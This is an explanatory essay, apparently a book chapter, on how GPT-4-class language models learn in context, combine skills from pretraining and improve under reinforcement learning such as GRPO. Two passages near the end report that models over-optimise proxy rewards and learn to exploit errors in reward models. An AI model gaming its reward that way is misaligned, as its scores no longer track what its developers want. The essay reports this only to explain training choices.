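In-context learning can also be explained by the calculation the model is approximating, whichever heads carry it out. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, started from the fact that most documents stick to one subject and form. A short biography, for example, tends to give a person's name, then nationality, then occupation. To predict the next words well, a model has to infer what kind of document they belong to. A prompt with examples can make use of the same ability. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gave "Polish" the highest probability as the next word.

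On this account, the model keeps a weight for each task that the text might involve and averages the predictions of all of them:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt)

The sum is over tasks, and each example updates their weights by Bayes' rule. Suppose that 90% of the lists in the training data that pair countries with cities give the capital, and 10% give the largest city. The prompt contains "Turkey: Istanbul", "Australia: Sydney" and "Brazil: São Paulo". These cities aren't capitals, but people often think they are, so assume that each line is only four times as likely in a list of largest cities as in a list of capitals.

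| Examples read | Odds, largest city to capital | Weight on largest city |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 4 : 9 | 31% |
| 2 | 16 : 9 | 64% |
| 3 | 64 : 9 | 88% |

After the three examples, the model should favour Toronto over Ottawa if the next line begins with "Canada:", even though it would have strongly favoured Ottawa without them.

Xie and colleagues proved that, with enough examples, such a model's most probable answer becomes the best possible one, even though prompts look odd compared with normal text. For example, a prompt may go straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", which biographies rarely do. The proof assumes that each example reveals more about the task than the odd format obscures, and that the training data could have contained the task. No number of examples can raise a task's weight from zero, so examples can only help the model find a task it already has.

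The Bayesian account separates recognising a task from being able to do it. GPT-4 seems to recognise base 9 problems but solve them unreliably, which would explain why worked examples helped only up to a point. Once the model has identified the task, more evidence about what the task is can't help much.

Language models follow Bayes' rule only roughly. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tested pretrained models from five families and found that the larger and more capable ones were more consistent with the rule. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trend in seven models with 3 to 70 billion weights, whose estimates occasionally matched the exact Bayesian answer. But *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that language models generally violate the rule when they update on evidence in the prompt.

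The errors can be systematic. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, asked models to track quantities such as the bias of a die while the true value changed. The models' estimates roughly followed Bayes' rule, except that older evidence counted for less. If each older example in the list of cities counted for 80% as much as the one after it, and the initial 10% was not discounted, the weight after three examples would be about 77% instead of 88%. Some discounting is sensible when the true value keeps changing, but it is a mistake when all the examples in a prompt illustrate the same task.

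*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) applied the Bayesian account to prompts that lead a model to adopt a persona. The account predicts that the first few examples may have little effect before a few more suddenly change the model's behaviour, because each example multiplies the odds of the persona. The account is therefore useful for predicting the effect of examples, even if the model's arithmetic is only approximately Bayesian.

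### Learning tasks that were not in the training data

The strict Bayesian account implies that a model can learn a task from its prompt only if the task was in its training data. This is nearly impossible to test with ordinary text, because nobody can list the tasks it contains. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) instead trained small transformers only on number problems, so the researchers knew exactly which tasks the training data contained.

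Each task was a hidden rule that multiplied each of eight numbers by a fixed coefficient and added up the results, and the researchers added random noise. With two numbers and no noise, a prompt might show that (1, 0) gives 2 and (0, 1) gives −3. The coefficients must then be 2 and −3, so (1, 1) gives −1. The real prompts had up to 16 examples, and the models had to predict the result for each new set of numbers.

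Raventós and colleagues varied the number of different rules in a model's training data, then tested the model on new rules. They compared its answers with two standard methods. The first assumes that the hidden rule is one of the training rules and weights each by how well it fits the examples, as the Bayesian account describes. The second, ridge regression, works out the coefficients from the examples and lets them take any value. In the example above, if the closest training rule had coefficients 2 and −2, the first method might give 0, while the second would give a value close to −1.

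Models trained on up to about 64 rules behaved like the first method and did badly on new rules. With more rules, their answers moved towards those of ridge regression. The researchers placed the threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 rules, because the effect of further training reversed there. Further training on the same rules made models below the threshold rely more on those rules, but it made models above the threshold better at new ones, until they did about as well as the best possible method.

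This is surprising because a model that only minimised its training loss would have kept to the list of known rules, which gives the lowest possible loss on the training tasks. These models instead learned a general method with a slightly higher loss. The number of rules they needed roughly doubled when the problems had 16 numbers instead of eight, while the range of possible rules grew far faster.

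But *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni, 2023) found that transformers trained on several families of mathematical functions failed outside those families. One model had learned both straight lines and sine waves. Given points from a new line or a new wave, it identified the family and predicted further points well. When the points came from a weighted sum of a line and a wave, it did reasonably well if one part dominated, but it hadn't learned to add the two, and its predictions were erratic when both contributed substantially.

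The models also did worse on waves whose frequencies were very rare in training. In another test, a model trained only on rules with a few non-zero coefficients did poorly on rules in which every coefficient was non-zero. Both kinds of rule are linear, so a model can fail even on tasks fairly similar to those it trained on.

These results are compatible because the tests differed in what was new. Raventós and colleagues drew the new rules from the same distribution as the old ones, so the problems were new but of a familiar type, whereas a sum of a line and a wave was a new type of problem. Varied training can evidently teach a model a general method for a whole family of tasks, including ones it has never seen, but that method may be useless for the next family. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) similarly distinguishes tasks that lie between those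 seen in training from tasks outside the region that the training tasks cover.

These findings are harder to apply to language because, as Raventós and colleagues noted, nobody knows how to divide a large body of text into tasks or measure how diverse they are. They thought their result might help explain why language models can do tasks quite unlike their training text. Yadlowsky and colleagues concluded more cautiously that in-context learning may depend mostly on how much the training data cover. GPT-4's results fit both views, since it did well on new questions in well-covered subjects and badly when researchers changed familiar rules. A huge and varied body of text may cover so many families that few everyday requests fall outside all of them. Language models may also be better at combining skills than these small transformers were at adding functions, but that needs separate evidence.

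### GPT-4 itself

Nobody has reported observing any of these mechanisms inside GPT-4, and outsiders can't look for them because OpenAI hasn't released its weights. The largest model in the switch-off experiments described here had about 20 billion weights, far fewer than GPT-3, and OpenAI never disclosed GPT-4's size. The balance between induction heads and function-vector heads shifted even between 70 million and 7 billion weights, so GPT-4 may not have the same balance as any of these models. Researchers haven't agreed on an explanation for open models either, and *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, still describes the mechanism of in-context learning as an open question.

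The evidence that GPT-4 learned from its prompts in one of these ways is therefore indirect. It was a transformer trained to predict the next token, like the models in these experiments, and worked examples improved its base-9 addition. These facts make the explanation plausible, but they don't show which mechanism GPT-4 used for a given task, or whether it used one that nobody has identified yet.

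## How skills learned in pretraining combine into untrained ones

In some of its most striking successes on unfamiliar tasks, GPT-4 combined familiar things, such as rhyme and a proof about primes. If a model learns separate skills from its training text and can use them together, it can do many tasks that the text never contained. But models can't always combine the skills they have learned. A small transformer that had learned both straight lines and sine waves couldn't reliably handle their sum.

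### Why lower loss should improve combinations

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) argues that as models grow, they should improve at combinations of skills almost as fast as at single skills. The argument is about excess loss, the part of the loss that a better model could remove. The rest is unavoidable because a writer could have continued the text in several ways.

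Part of a model's excess loss comes from misunderstanding the text. Suppose a text says that councillors refused demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. A person knows that "they" means the councillors, but a model that gives each reading a probability of 0.5 has an excess loss of about 0.69 on that choice. In one well-known set of measurements, a model with ten times as many weights and ten times as much training text had roughly half the excess loss.

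Suppose that understanding each text takes four skills, and that a model makes mistakes on 10% of texts. A model ten times larger, with half the excess loss, makes mistakes on about 5%. If texts are joined at random in twos, each joined text takes eight skills, or four pairs, and the larger model makes mistakes on about 10% of the joined texts. Its error rate on four pairs of skills therefore matches the smaller model's on four single skills. Arora and Goyal proved that if skills are distributed at random over a huge number of texts, mistakes on a few texts can seriously affect only a few skills. Any guarantee this gives for single skills in the smaller model also holds for pairs in the larger one. Another tenfold increase extends it to groups of four.

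The proof depends on these assumptions:

- Excess loss keeps falling with scale as it has in past measurements.
- A model's mistakes on multiple-choice questions about a text closely track its excess loss.
- The skills that each text needs are an independent random draw.
- The test texts come from the same distribution as the training texts.

The random draw is the most doubtful of these assumptions. Real texts pair integrals with physics far more often than with beekeeping, and a model can do badly on rare combinations without raising its average loss much. The last assumption means the theory doesn't cover tasks unlike the training text, such as planning with renamed blocks. Arora and Goyal also took the fall in loss on unseen text as given, so they didn't explain how a model combines skills.

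Memorising combinations of skills can't be enough, because training text covers too few of them. There are about 8.25 trillion ways to choose five skills from 1,000. One 50-token example of each would take about 400 trillion tokens, while developers of large models have typically trained on trillions or tens of trillions. Fewer tokens could be enough in principle, because a text that uses ten skills contains 252 different sets of five. If every 100-token text used ten skills and no set of five recurred, about 3 trillion tokens would cover them all. But people constantly reuse the same combinations, so a real corpus of that size would miss most of them.

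### Writing with several skills at once

In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) built a test from this argument. They listed 101 skills that Wikipedia covers, such as metaphor and modus ponens (inferring Q from "if P then Q" and P), and 100 uncommon topics, such as sewing. They then drew k skills and a topic at random and asked a model to write about the topic in at most k − 1 sentences, using all the skills. They included a definition and an example of each skill in the prompt, and used a second prompt to ask the model to improve its answer.

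One question asked for a text about duelling that included a metaphor, a self-serving bias, some everyday physics and an argument from what is usually true. GPT-4 wrote in the voice of a duellist who was as sure of winning as of an object falling to the ground, and who would blame any defeat on the uneven field. The researchers took more than seven minutes on average to answer a four-skill question like this one.

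A text earned one point for each skill it used and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping within the length limit. GPT-4 graded every text three times, and the majority decided each point. Each model wrote three texts per combination and only the best result counted, so the scores are closer to pass@3 than to pass@1. The table gives the percentage of combinations that earned full marks. The strictest version left out the 17 most common skills and gave no credit for a skill if the text named it.

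| Skills | GPT-4 | GPT-4, strictest version | GPT-4, graded by LLaMA-2 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94 | 95 | 90 | 53 |
| 3 | 68 | 66 | 87 | 20 |
| 4 | 52 | 48 | 57 | 8 |
| 5 | 36 | 12 | 63 | 4 |
| 6 | 29 | 8 | 27 | not tested |

GPT-4 graded its own work, so its grades may be biased. LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, usually gave higher grades, but it graded only 30 combinations for each number of skills and was biased towards models from its own family. Yu and colleagues also had five language researchers grade five of GPT-4's texts. The researchers' grades differed from one another about as much as GPT-4's differed from their average. By that measure GPT-4 is a tolerable grader, though five texts are a very small sample.

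To estimate how many combinations were new, Yu and colleagues measured how common the skills and topics were in RedPajama, an open training corpus of at most about 50 billion sentences. With the commonest skills removed, the average frequency was at most 1.44% for a skill and 0.22% for a topic. If skills occur independently, the expected number of appearances of a given five-skill combination on a given topic is at most

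0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 50 billion ≈ 0.07

So at most about 7% of the combinations should appear in the corpus, but GPT-4 earned full marks on 12%. Even if it succeeded on every combination in the corpus, more than a third of the combinations it succeeded on must have been new. For six skills, the figures are 0.1% and 8%, so nearly all of them would be new.

The five-skill result holds only narrowly. GPT-4's training data may have been larger than RedPajama, and a corpus twice the size would raise the 7% to 14%. The six-skill result would still hold for a corpus 80 times larger, but it is probably based on two or three texts, because only about a third of the hundred random sets would contain none of the 17 common skills. Yu and colleagues also tested only pairs of skills for independence, and skills that tend to occur together would make some combinations much more common than the formula implies.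 GPT-4 very likely wrote some combinations it had never seen, but the exact share is uncertain.

Preliminary results also suggested that fine-tuning on example answers improves Skill-Mix scores somewhat. So a model that can already combine skills may still get better at it through training, at least when the training is supervised.

### Which documents a model draws on

A model could also solve a new problem by applying a procedure it learned from other examples. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the pretraining documents that influenced the answers of two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. They asked each model 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line through two points.

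Ruis and colleagues estimated each document's influence on an answer, meaning how much the answer's probability would change if the model were retrained without that document. Retraining to measure this directly would take far too much compute, so they used influence functions, which approximate the change using the trained model. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens in all, by their influence on each answer.

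The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. The wider sample did contain some of the missing answers. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, documents outside the top 500 gave the results of individual steps.

The documents that most influenced the models' answers to slope questions often explained how to calculate a slope. One was a JavaScript function containing the formula (y2 − y1) / (x2 − x1). Such documents were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. A document that influenced one slope answer also tended to influence the others, even though the questions used different numbers. Most factual questions did not share influential documents in this way.

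This is good evidence that the models had learned a method, but the method was in the training data, so the slope questions were new problems of a familiar type. Ruis and colleagues generally found no correlation between the documents' influence on different kinds of mathematical question, although code was influential for all of them. They sampled only a small part of the training data and acknowledged that the models might instead depend on rare documents outside the sample, but thought this unlikely for such simple arithmetic.

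Influence scores are estimates, so evidence from a training experiment is useful. In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on instructions, including the source code of algorithms. The models learned to carry out such instructions, though less reliably than when given them in the prompt.

### Where long calculations go wrong

Each step in multiplication uses the results of earlier ones, so a mistake can carry forward, whereas in Skill-Mix a weak metaphor doesn't spoil the logic in the next sentence. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found in *Faith and Fate* that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time, and its accuracy fell to near zero as the numbers grew towards five digits. It also got worse at logic puzzles about who lives in which house as the puzzles included more houses and more attributes to work out for each,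 such as the owner's pet or car. Solved examples in the prompt did not change the trend.

Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems because they could not fine-tune GPT-4. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had practised, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. Training it to write out every step had the same result. This was supervised training of an older model, but it shows that practice can greatly improve performance on similar problems without the gain extending far beyond them.

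Dziri and colleagues checked the models' written steps and separated those that were wrong in themselves from those done correctly on an earlier wrong result. The second kind was usually more common, so the models could often do single steps but couldn't keep a whole calculation correct. In multiplications of a four-digit by a two-digit number, a size held out of training, 82.3% of the correct final answers came after at least one error in the working, which suggests that the models were partly relying on memory.

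Small error rates compound over many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. At 98% per step, the chance of getting 20 steps right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

| Accuracy per step | 20 steps correct | 100 steps correct |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 67% | 13% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that the same arithmetic makes small improvements valuable. Raising accuracy from 98% to 99% per step barely changes the score on a test of single steps, but it nearly triples the success rate on a 100-step problem. Reinforcement learning on similar problems could therefore greatly raise scores on long problems by making familiar steps more reliable, without teaching any new ones.

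Real models don't have a constant error rate, and they sometimes correct themselves. If a model with a 2% error rate also has a 2% chance at each step of recovering from an earlier error, its success rate over 100 steps is about 51% instead of 13%. GPT-4's multiplication, however, seems to have been less accurate than a constant error rate would predict. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes nine single-digit products. Counting only these, GPT-4's 59% overall accuracy implies about 94% accuracy on each product, which would predict 23% accuracy for two five-digit numbers. GPT-4 did much worse, so its steps probably became less reliable as the problems grew.

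Dziri and colleagues suggested that transformers may be inherently limited at such tasks. Their proofs that success decays exponentially assume that the error rate per step stays above some fixed level and that recovery from errors is rare. Training can change both, and o1-preview's near-perfect score on ordinary Blocksworld problems is a reason to doubt that GPT-4's failures reflected a permanent limit.

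### Whether models reuse the same parts

A model might store a skill once and use it in many settings, or it might learn each combination separately. The best evidence that models reuse skills comes from programming. In *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026) compared a model's internal activity when it was about to write two different functions, such as one that adds up digits and one that multiplies them. They averaged the difference over several programming languages and added the average to the model's activity in a language they had left out. The model then usually wrote the second function, still in the language requested.

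They could also start from a prompt that specified neither function nor language, then add one edit for the function and another for the language. The model often wrote a working program for that function in that language. Adding a third edit, for whether the program should use a loop or call itself, was much harder. Nothing similar worked in Pythia, an older model with little training on code. Christensen and colleagues chose the models that did best in a preliminary test and used only four functions that these models could already write, so the success rates aren't typical. But they also fine-tuned models on invented algorithms in Python, and the models could then use those algorithms in other languages, which is hard to explain if models learn every combination separately.

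A model can predict well without learning reusable parts. Christensen and colleagues trained two small transformers on artificial data to the same loss. Combining edits worked in 99% of trials with one model but 9% with the other, which kept little of the relevant information where the researchers could edit it. *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2025) reports that transformers learned reusable operations much better when their weights started small and training kept pushing them towards zero.

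Researchers have also found that different tasks use many of the same attention heads, but this is weak evidence for shared skills. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) identified the heads and layers that mattered most for each of six tasks in small open models. Disabling the parts identified for one task hurt that task only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling the parts identified for another. With a different method of identifying the parts, the difference was 5.4 points. Many of the shared parts were evidently useful for almost every task. A head that two tasks share may also respond to different information in each, according to *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026).

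Other experiments show that skills that work alone can fail when combined. In *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), researchers added skills to frozen models as small blocks of trained weights. Two models combined these skills with median accuracies of 98.0% and 95.3%, but accuracy fell when the researchers replaced the blocks with others trained separately on the same operations. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025), Liu, Xu and colleagues gave open models examples of simple tasks and then asked for a task that combined them. The models generally struggled to combine the skills, and the simple examples sometimes worsened their performance.

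These results favour partial reuse. Models seem to develop reusable parts where the training data combine the same elements in many ways, as code does with functions and languages. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reports that, in controlled reinforcement learning experiments, models needed both to know the individual skills and to encounter them in combination.

The same explanation would fit GPT-4, though nobody outside OpenAI can check it. People write verse about almost every subject, so a model has many chances to learn rhyme separately from what a poem is about. But they rarely write out sums in base 9, so a model has much less reason to learn how to carry separately from the number ten.

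## How reinforcement learning changes a pretrained model

Reinforcement learning makes a model's better answers more likely, so it can improve a skill the model already shows some of the time. For example, GPT-4 got some base-9 sums right and others wrong. How much training can improve a skill depends largely on how often the model succeeds at the start.

### One training step

One training step in RLVR goes like this:

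1. The model writes several answers to each problem. It picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has assigned, so the answers differ.
2. An automatic check gives each answer a reward, such as 1 or 0.
3. Training adjusts the weights so that the better answers become more likely and the worse ones less likely.

Training makes an answer more likely by raising the probability of each token in it, given the preceding text. If only the final result earns a reward, every token gets the same credit. A correct solution to 17 × 24 may include a pointless detour, which then also becomes more likely. Over many attempts this effect mostly cancels out, because the detour also appears in wrong answers.

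Unlike in supervised fine-tuning, the model can learn only from answers it has written itself.

The Chinese company DeepSeek described a large training run of this kind in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The run started from a base model and used no supervised fine-tuning. In each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 problems, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics contest for American school pupils, the model's pass@1, its average accuracy with one attempt per problem, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

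DeepSeek used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for RLVR that it had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead compares each answer with the other answers to the same problem. The advantage of an answer, which determines how strongly training pushes its probability up or down, is

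A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

For a group of 16 answers with rewards of 0 or 1, this gives:

| Correct answers | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

Mroueh (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that GRPO mainly reinforces successes when they are rare, and mainly penalises failures when the model is usually right. If all 16 answers to a problem are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from that problem in that step.

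### What the training aims for

A reward is usually only a proxy for what developers want, and Lambert warns that training can over-optimise it. Developers therefore often add a KL penalty, which holds the model close to the one it started from. The full objective is to maximise

E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the starting model, π is the model in training, and E[r(y)] is the average reward of π's answers y. The KL term is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over π's answers, so it grows as π more often gives answers that π₀ rarely gave. The number β sets the strength of this penalty. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that RLHF and RLVR share this objective and differ only in the source of the reward, though practical methods such as GRPO only approximate the objective.

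If a model could take on any probabilities at all, the best solution would be

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Each answer's starting probability is multiplied by exp(r/β), then divided by Z so that the probabilities add up to 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof, which rewrites the objective as β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* maximises the objective.

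Suppose the starting model gives the user who is panicking about a presentation the brusque reply 60% of the time and the sympathetic one 40%, and the reward model scores the sympathetic reply one point higher. With β = 1, the odds of the sympathetic reply are multiplied by e, about 2.72, and its probability rises to 64%. With β = 0.5, the odds are multiplied by about 7.4 and the probability rises to 83%.

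With a reward of 0 or 1, every correct answer gets the same factor, so only the total probability of success matters. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives an exact formula, which amounts to multiplying the odds of success by exp(1/β), or about 22,000 when β = 0.1.

| Success rate before training | Ideal success rate after training |
|---|---|
| 10% | 99.96% |
| 1% | 99.6% |
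| 1 in 10,000 | 69% |
| 1 in a million | 2% |
| 0 | 0 |

The large gap between the third and fourth rows comes from the size of the KL penalty. A model with starting success rate p needs a KL of at least −log p to become correct all the time. For a 10% success rate this is 2.3, and multiplying by β gives a penalty of 0.23, much less than the reward of 1. For a success rate of one in a million the penalty is 1.38, which is more than the reward, so the ideal model still usually fails.

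Strictly speaking, the last row never applies to a language model, because the model gives every possible text some probability. But if a correct proof has a starting probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, its probability is still effectively zero after being multiplied by 22,000. A success rate above zero also doesn't always mean that the model has some ability. A checker that looks only at the final result rewards lucky guesses too, and a guess on a question with four options is right a quarter of the time.

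The formula preserves the proportions among correct answers. If two-thirds of a model's correct solutions used algebra and one-third used trial and error, the same would be true after ideal training. Real models may not preserve these proportions. Dymetman argues that a network can easily learn to repeat one correct answer, but that keeping the full range of correct answers in proportion is much harder and sometimes impossible.

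Dymetman illustrated this with a tiny model that writes three-token sequences, which count as correct if the first and last tokens match. The model's choice of each token depends only on the one before it, so it can't make the last token depend directly on the first. As he weakened the penalty, the share of correct sequences rose from about 35% to nearly 100%, but the model wrote only a few of the nine correct sequences. Dymetman presents this loss of variety as a likely tendency and doesn't claim to have proved it for large models. Pass@k experiments can test whether large models lose variety in this way.

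The factor of 22,000 also depends on β. In *DeepSeek-R1*, β was 0.001, which raises the factor to exp(1,000), a number with more than 400 digits. GRPO increases it further because it divides the rewards by their standard deviation, which at a 1% success rate widens the gap between a right and a wrong answer from 1 to about 10. Some researchers omit the penalty, as *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) did to encourage exploration. With settings like these, the penalty does little to stop a model from learning a rare answer. The bigger obstacle is that training can't reinforce an answer until the model has produced it.

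### The model has to succeed at least once

If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. In the other 85% of cases, the problem gives GRPO no learning signal. At a success rate of one in a million, about one in 62,500 groups of 16 attempts contains a success. If every problem in DeepSeek's training run had been that hard, and the model hadn't improved along the way, its 5.3 million answers would have included about five correct ones.

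*Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes problems that the model never solves as a critical challenge for training that rewards only the final outcome. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, filters out these problems. This saves computation, but the model still learns nothing from them.

Progress can speed up once it begins. When a model's success rate rises from 1% to 2%, the share of 16-attempt groups with at least one success rises from 15% to 28%, so training has more successes to reinforce. A model can therefore seem stuck on a problem for a long time and then improve quickly, so a short run that shows no gain isn't good evidence that a longer one would fail.

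GPT-4's score of 3 out of 45 on hard Leetcode problems therefore doesn't measure how much it could have learned from reinforcement learning. If it had about a 7% chance on each problem, 16 attempts at a problem would include at least one success to reinforce about two-thirds of the time. If it always solved the same three problems and never the other 42, there would be no successes on those 42 to reinforce and no failures on the three to correct.

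### How much information a reward carries

Suppose a model writes a 20,000-token solution and the checker marks it wrong. The model receives a single pass-or-fail result, which carries at most one bit of information, enough to decide between two equally likely possibilities. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information in each result is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

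This is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.47 bits when p is 10%, and 0.08 bits when p is 1%. At 1%, a success is very informative but rare, and a failure adds little information because it is expected. The information is also only 0.08 bits when p is 99%, so turning a good model into an extremely reliable one is slow. The formula doesn't depend on the length of the answer.

The philosopher Toby Ord compared this with pretraining in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). Specifying one token out of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, but a model can predict much of the text after some training, so Ord estimated that each token provides about 3 bits for most of pretraining. A reasoning model may write over 10,000 tokens before it gets a reward, so it gets less than 0.0001 bits per token. He guessed that an attempt at a long software task might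 take a million tokens. He concluded that reinforcement learning provides between a thousand and a million times less information than pretraining for the same computation.

The 5.3 million correctness rewards in DeepSeek's run carried at most 5.3 million bits, or about 0.7 megabytes. Ord estimated GPT-4's training data at about 10 trillion tokens, a figure OpenAI has never confirmed. At 3 bits per token, that would be about 30 trillion bits.

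Ord suspects that models trained with reinforcement learning will become very good at the tasks they practise, without the broad improvements in untrained areas that came with more pretraining. But his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and he acknowledges that they may matter less than they seem to. Much of the information in pretraining, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment, has little value, whereas success or failure at a task is nearly always relevant to that task.

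A few bits of information can also have a large effect if training only has to select among things the model can already do. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one option from a million if each answer halves the remaining options. Rewards are rarely that efficient, but the comparison shows why the amount of information a model receives is a poor measure of how much it improves. If a base model sometimes works through a problem carefully and sometimes guesses, training may only need to make it work carefully every time, which could raise its scores on thousands of problems.

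### Training a model with 13 numbers

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested how small such a change can be. They froze the 7.6 billion weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model that had already been through post-training, and added an adjustment to each weight matrix. Each adjustment could use only the matrix's strongest directions (roughly, the patterns that contribute most to its output), mixed in fixed random proportions. They then used GRPO to train only 13 numbers, shared across the whole model, that set the strength of these mixes. At 16 bits each, the 13 numbers take up 26 bytes.

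After training on the 7,500 training problems of GSM-8K, the model solved 91% of the test problems, which were new but of the same type. It isn't clear how much it improved, because Morris and colleagues give two different starting scores. Their text gives 76%, which would mean a gain of 15 points. But their results table lists 88.2% for this model and 76.0% for a smaller one, which would mean a gain of about 3 points.

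The researchers' second experiment is more informative. They trained the model on 8,523 harder problems and tested it on six sets of mathematics problems, including GSM-8K. The table shows the percentage of problems solved. The first and last rows come from an earlier study whose setup the researchers followed.

| Numbers trained | GSM-8K | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | Average of all six sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
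| None | 88.2 | 64.6 | 30.0 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 54.5 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 57.5 | 53.2 |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 62.5 | 55.2 |

On average, training 13 numbers produced about two-thirds of the gain from full training, and training 196 produced 87%. The 13 numbers hold 208 bits, or about 0.02 bits for each training problem, so they can't have stored the solutions or any substantial new knowledge of mathematics. The model must already have had most of what it needed. Morris and colleagues suggest that the training may mainly have changed its answering style, for example by making answers longer, which is known to help with mathematics.

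Supervised fine-tuning did much worse than reinforcement learning when so few parameters were trained. In the GSM-8K experiment, it reached 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, compared with 91% and 95% for reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues think this is because a written example doesn't show which of its features matter, so the model has to use some of its limited capacity to learn the wording along with the method. A reward carries much less information, but all of it is about whether the model's attempt succeeded.

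These results were weaker for Llama models, which barely improved when the researchers trained fewer than five parameters and generally needed about ten times as many as Qwen models to do equally well. The researchers say Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters, which suggests that a model of GPT-4's class might need very few, but the researchers tested only mathematics.

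The experiment also provides little evidence about whether a small amount of reinforcement learning is enough. The change to the model was small, but the GSM-8K training went through the 7,500 problems three times with four attempts at each problem each time, or 90,000 attempts in total. Testing that claim requires experiments that limit the training itself, such as those in which researchers trained a model on a single example.

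### Ways around the limits

Developers can repeat the training with the improved model as the new starting point. With β = 0.1, an ideal first round raises a success rate from one in a million to about 2%. If the KL penalty then measures distance from this new model, an ideal second round raises the success rate to 99.8%. *DeepSeek-R1* reports replacing the reference model every 400 steps, so the penalty did not measure the final model's distance from the original one. *DeepSeekMath* reports significant gains from repeated rounds, mostly in the first. DeepSeek also updated the reward model between rounds, which may account for part of those gains. Repeated rounds relax the penalty, but they can't help with a problem the model never solves.

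Training on easier problems first can help when a model almost never solves a hard one. Suppose a hard problem requires three independent steps, and the model gets each one right 1% of the time. It then solves the whole problem one time in a million, so 16 attempts will almost never include a success. But a developer can first train the model on problems that need only one of the steps. If that raises its success rate on each step to 50%, the model solves the full problem 12.5% of the time, and 16 attempts include at least one success in 88% of cases. This can work even if the only feedback on each attempt is whether it was right or wrong. However, the model must be able to combine steps it has practised separately, which models often fail to do.

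Shorter problems also provide more information for the same computation. If the easy problems take 500 tokens instead of 20,000, the model gets 40 rewards instead of one for the same amount of text. Ord allows for this and notes that his lowest estimates apply to the longest tasks, which usually come after training on shorter ones.

Another option is to give more detailed feedback. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) points out that an answer may meet some requirements and not others, so a single verdict of right or wrong can be too coarse. If a program gets a point for each of ten tests it passes, its score has 11 possible values and carries up to about 3.5 bits of information. More importantly, a program that passes six tests scores higher than one that passes none, so the model can improve before it has written a program that passes all ten.

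In *DeepSeekMath*, rewarding each step of a solution worked better than rewarding only the outcome. But scoring the steps required a trained reward model, and DeepSeek had found that models learn to exploit errors in such reward models during large-scale training. It therefore avoided using them to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model in the 10,400-step run. Simply checking the final answer provides less information but is harder to exploit.

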